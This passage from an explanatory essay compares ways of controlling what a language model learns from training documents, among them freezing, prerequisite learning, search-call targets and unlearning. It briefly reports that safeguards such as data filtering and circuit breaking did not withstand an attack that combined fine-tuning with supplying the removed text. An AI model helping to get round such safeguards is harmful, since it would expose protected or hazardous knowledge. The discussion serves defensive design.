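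Freezing makes training on ordinary instructions somewhat less effective. After training on 15,000 examples from the Alpaca dataset, the attention-only model's preferred rate on a test of general helpfulness was 47.2%, compared with 50.5% for full training and 38.8% before either kind of training. A bigger concern is that the choice of which weights to freeze depends on the model. At 7 to 8 billion parameters, training the whole attention block no longer protected old knowledge, and Kaplan and colleagues had to train only one type of weight matrix within it.

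Freezing also doesn't teach the student to say when it doesn't know an answer. The training targets still give a precise output for every turbine, so the averaging argument implies that the student will guess the outputs it can't store. This prediction is untested because the experiment didn't include questions about invented subjects.

*Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning* (2024) describes a way to address both problems. The developer trains one set of add-on weights on the facts, then trains a second set on the answers with the first in place. The student can draw the facts from the first set, so the second needs to learn only how to answer. The developer then discards the first set.

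The method works best with invented facts in several versions. One set of knowledge weights might encode that a fictional turbine reached 41 megawatts, and another that it reached 44. The same answering weights have to give 41 with the first set and 44 with the second, so they can't do well by memorizing either figure and have to use whatever is stored in the rest of the model. This requires more training runs and made-up documents, but no search tool afterwards.

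### The remedies side by side

The table includes the three forms of target rewriting. "Forgetting" means losing facts the student knew before training.

| Remedy | Harm it addresses | Needed in use | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention | Absorption and unsupported claims | Nothing extra | Refusing questions the student could answer |
| Stated uncertainty | Unsupported claims, and absorption if the target omits the fact | Nothing extra | Repeated sampling to set the confidence |
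| Search call | Absorption and unsupported claims | A search tool | Slower answers and careful checks for leaks |
| Documents in the training prompt | Absorption | Retrieval for every question | Longer prompts and no practice when retrieval fails |
| Student's own answers | Some unsupported claims, and most absorption | Nothing extra | Sampling, and the risk of repeating errors |
| Successful attempts only | Imitation of reasoning the student can't reproduce | Nothing extra | Several attempts per question and an answer key |
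| Freezing | Absorption and forgetting | Nothing extra | Weaker task learning, and tuning for each model |
| Self-distillation from an earlier copy | Forgetting | Nothing extra | A second model in memory during training; the facts still enter the weights |

For a student with a search tool that handles changing facts, search-call targets still look best because they also teach the student when to search. Putting documents in the training prompt is easier if the product retrieves for every question. Training on the student's own answers makes more sense when the student doesn't need to know what the documents contain.

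### What non-absorption achieves when the student can search

O'Brien and colleagues trained models on filtered data, and these models could still use the missing knowledge when it was in the prompt. The researchers tested the models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each based on a research abstract, with or without that abstract in the prompt.

Circuit breaking, a further safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen subject, made the models resist answering even when given the answer. None of the safeguards withstood an attack that combined further fine-tuning with supplying the text. This limit applies to target rewriting as well as data filtering, though the interventions differ. A student trained to search has also practiced finding and using the missing information.

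When a model is given an ordinary document, the developer wants it to use the text, but trying to remove facts after training can damage this ability. Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, applied six removal methods to models that had learned about invented authors. They then asked the models about those invented authors with the facts back in the prompt. On a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the methods reduced performance by 15.5% to 100%. Some models produced nonsense.

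Peng and colleagues largely fixed this by adding a training term that keeps the model's answers close to the original model's when the facts are in the prompt. Across three methods, the average score on Gemma rose from 0.54 to 0.98, and closed-book scores changed by only about 2 percentage points. Still, a developer who rewrites the Kestrel-4 answer before training doesn't need to remove the figure later or repair the damage that removal causes.

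A student can also recover some knowledge without a search by working it out. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) removed 20 well-known algorithms from language models and asked the models to solve problems that needed them. At least one of three models recovered 11 of the algorithms without a hint, and explicit hints helped further. Traces of the original knowledge may have survived the removal. Even so, keeping a method out of the weights gives less protection than keeping out an arbitrary figure, because a student can't work out from general engineering that the Kestrel-4 reached 41 megawatts.

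The search tool therefore now controls who sees the protected fact. Suppose the trial report names the injured engineer. The company's safety officer and an outside customer can use the same student, but the tool can return the full report to the officer and a version without the name to the customer. The tool has to enforce this difference itself, using the person's login. Telling the student to keep the name secret would be much weaker protection, because the name would already be in its context.

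O'Brien and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for hazardous knowledge, in which a provider lets its model consult sensitive databases only for trusted users. If the company later corrects the 41-megawatt figure, it can use a log of searches to find out who received the old one, which it couldn't do from the model's weights. The log is also sensitive because it records what people asked.

These controls disappear once the student's weights are public. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the model probably adds little when people could easily find the hazardous information themselves. That is less reassuring if the model can explain or combine sources that the person couldn't use alone.

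### The case for absorption

A student that has memorized the Kestrel-4's output can answer without waiting for a search or processing a page of results. It can also answer when the search service is down, and a bad search result can't make its answer wrong.

The medical scores in *RARE* show that retrieval can hurt a model that already knows the subject. On MedQA, a medical exam, QwQ-32B scored 85.7% from memory and 79.1% with retrieved documents, while DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, fell from 93.2% to 92.8%. But retrieval improved QwQ-32B's score on all six other tests, including from 20.2% to 71.9% on questions about legal cases. The MedQA result supports answering from memory when the student knows the material well, which a closed-book test can check.

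Deliberate absorption can also work well on a small collection. In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiment, the student answered 89% of questions about recent disasters without the articles. Suppose another student answers correctly 95% of the time when it has the right page and never when it doesn't. To match the first student, its search would have to find that page about 94% of the time. Many search systems fall short of that, but few developers will have a set of questions as thorough as the experiment's.

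Absorption is a sensible choice for stable, public facts that users need often, especially with self-distillation to protect older knowledge.

A student can work offline without absorbing the documents. A technician at a remote site could carry a laptop that holds the student, the turbine reports and a small search program. The student could then look up the output without a connection, and the company could replace the report the next time the laptop came back online.
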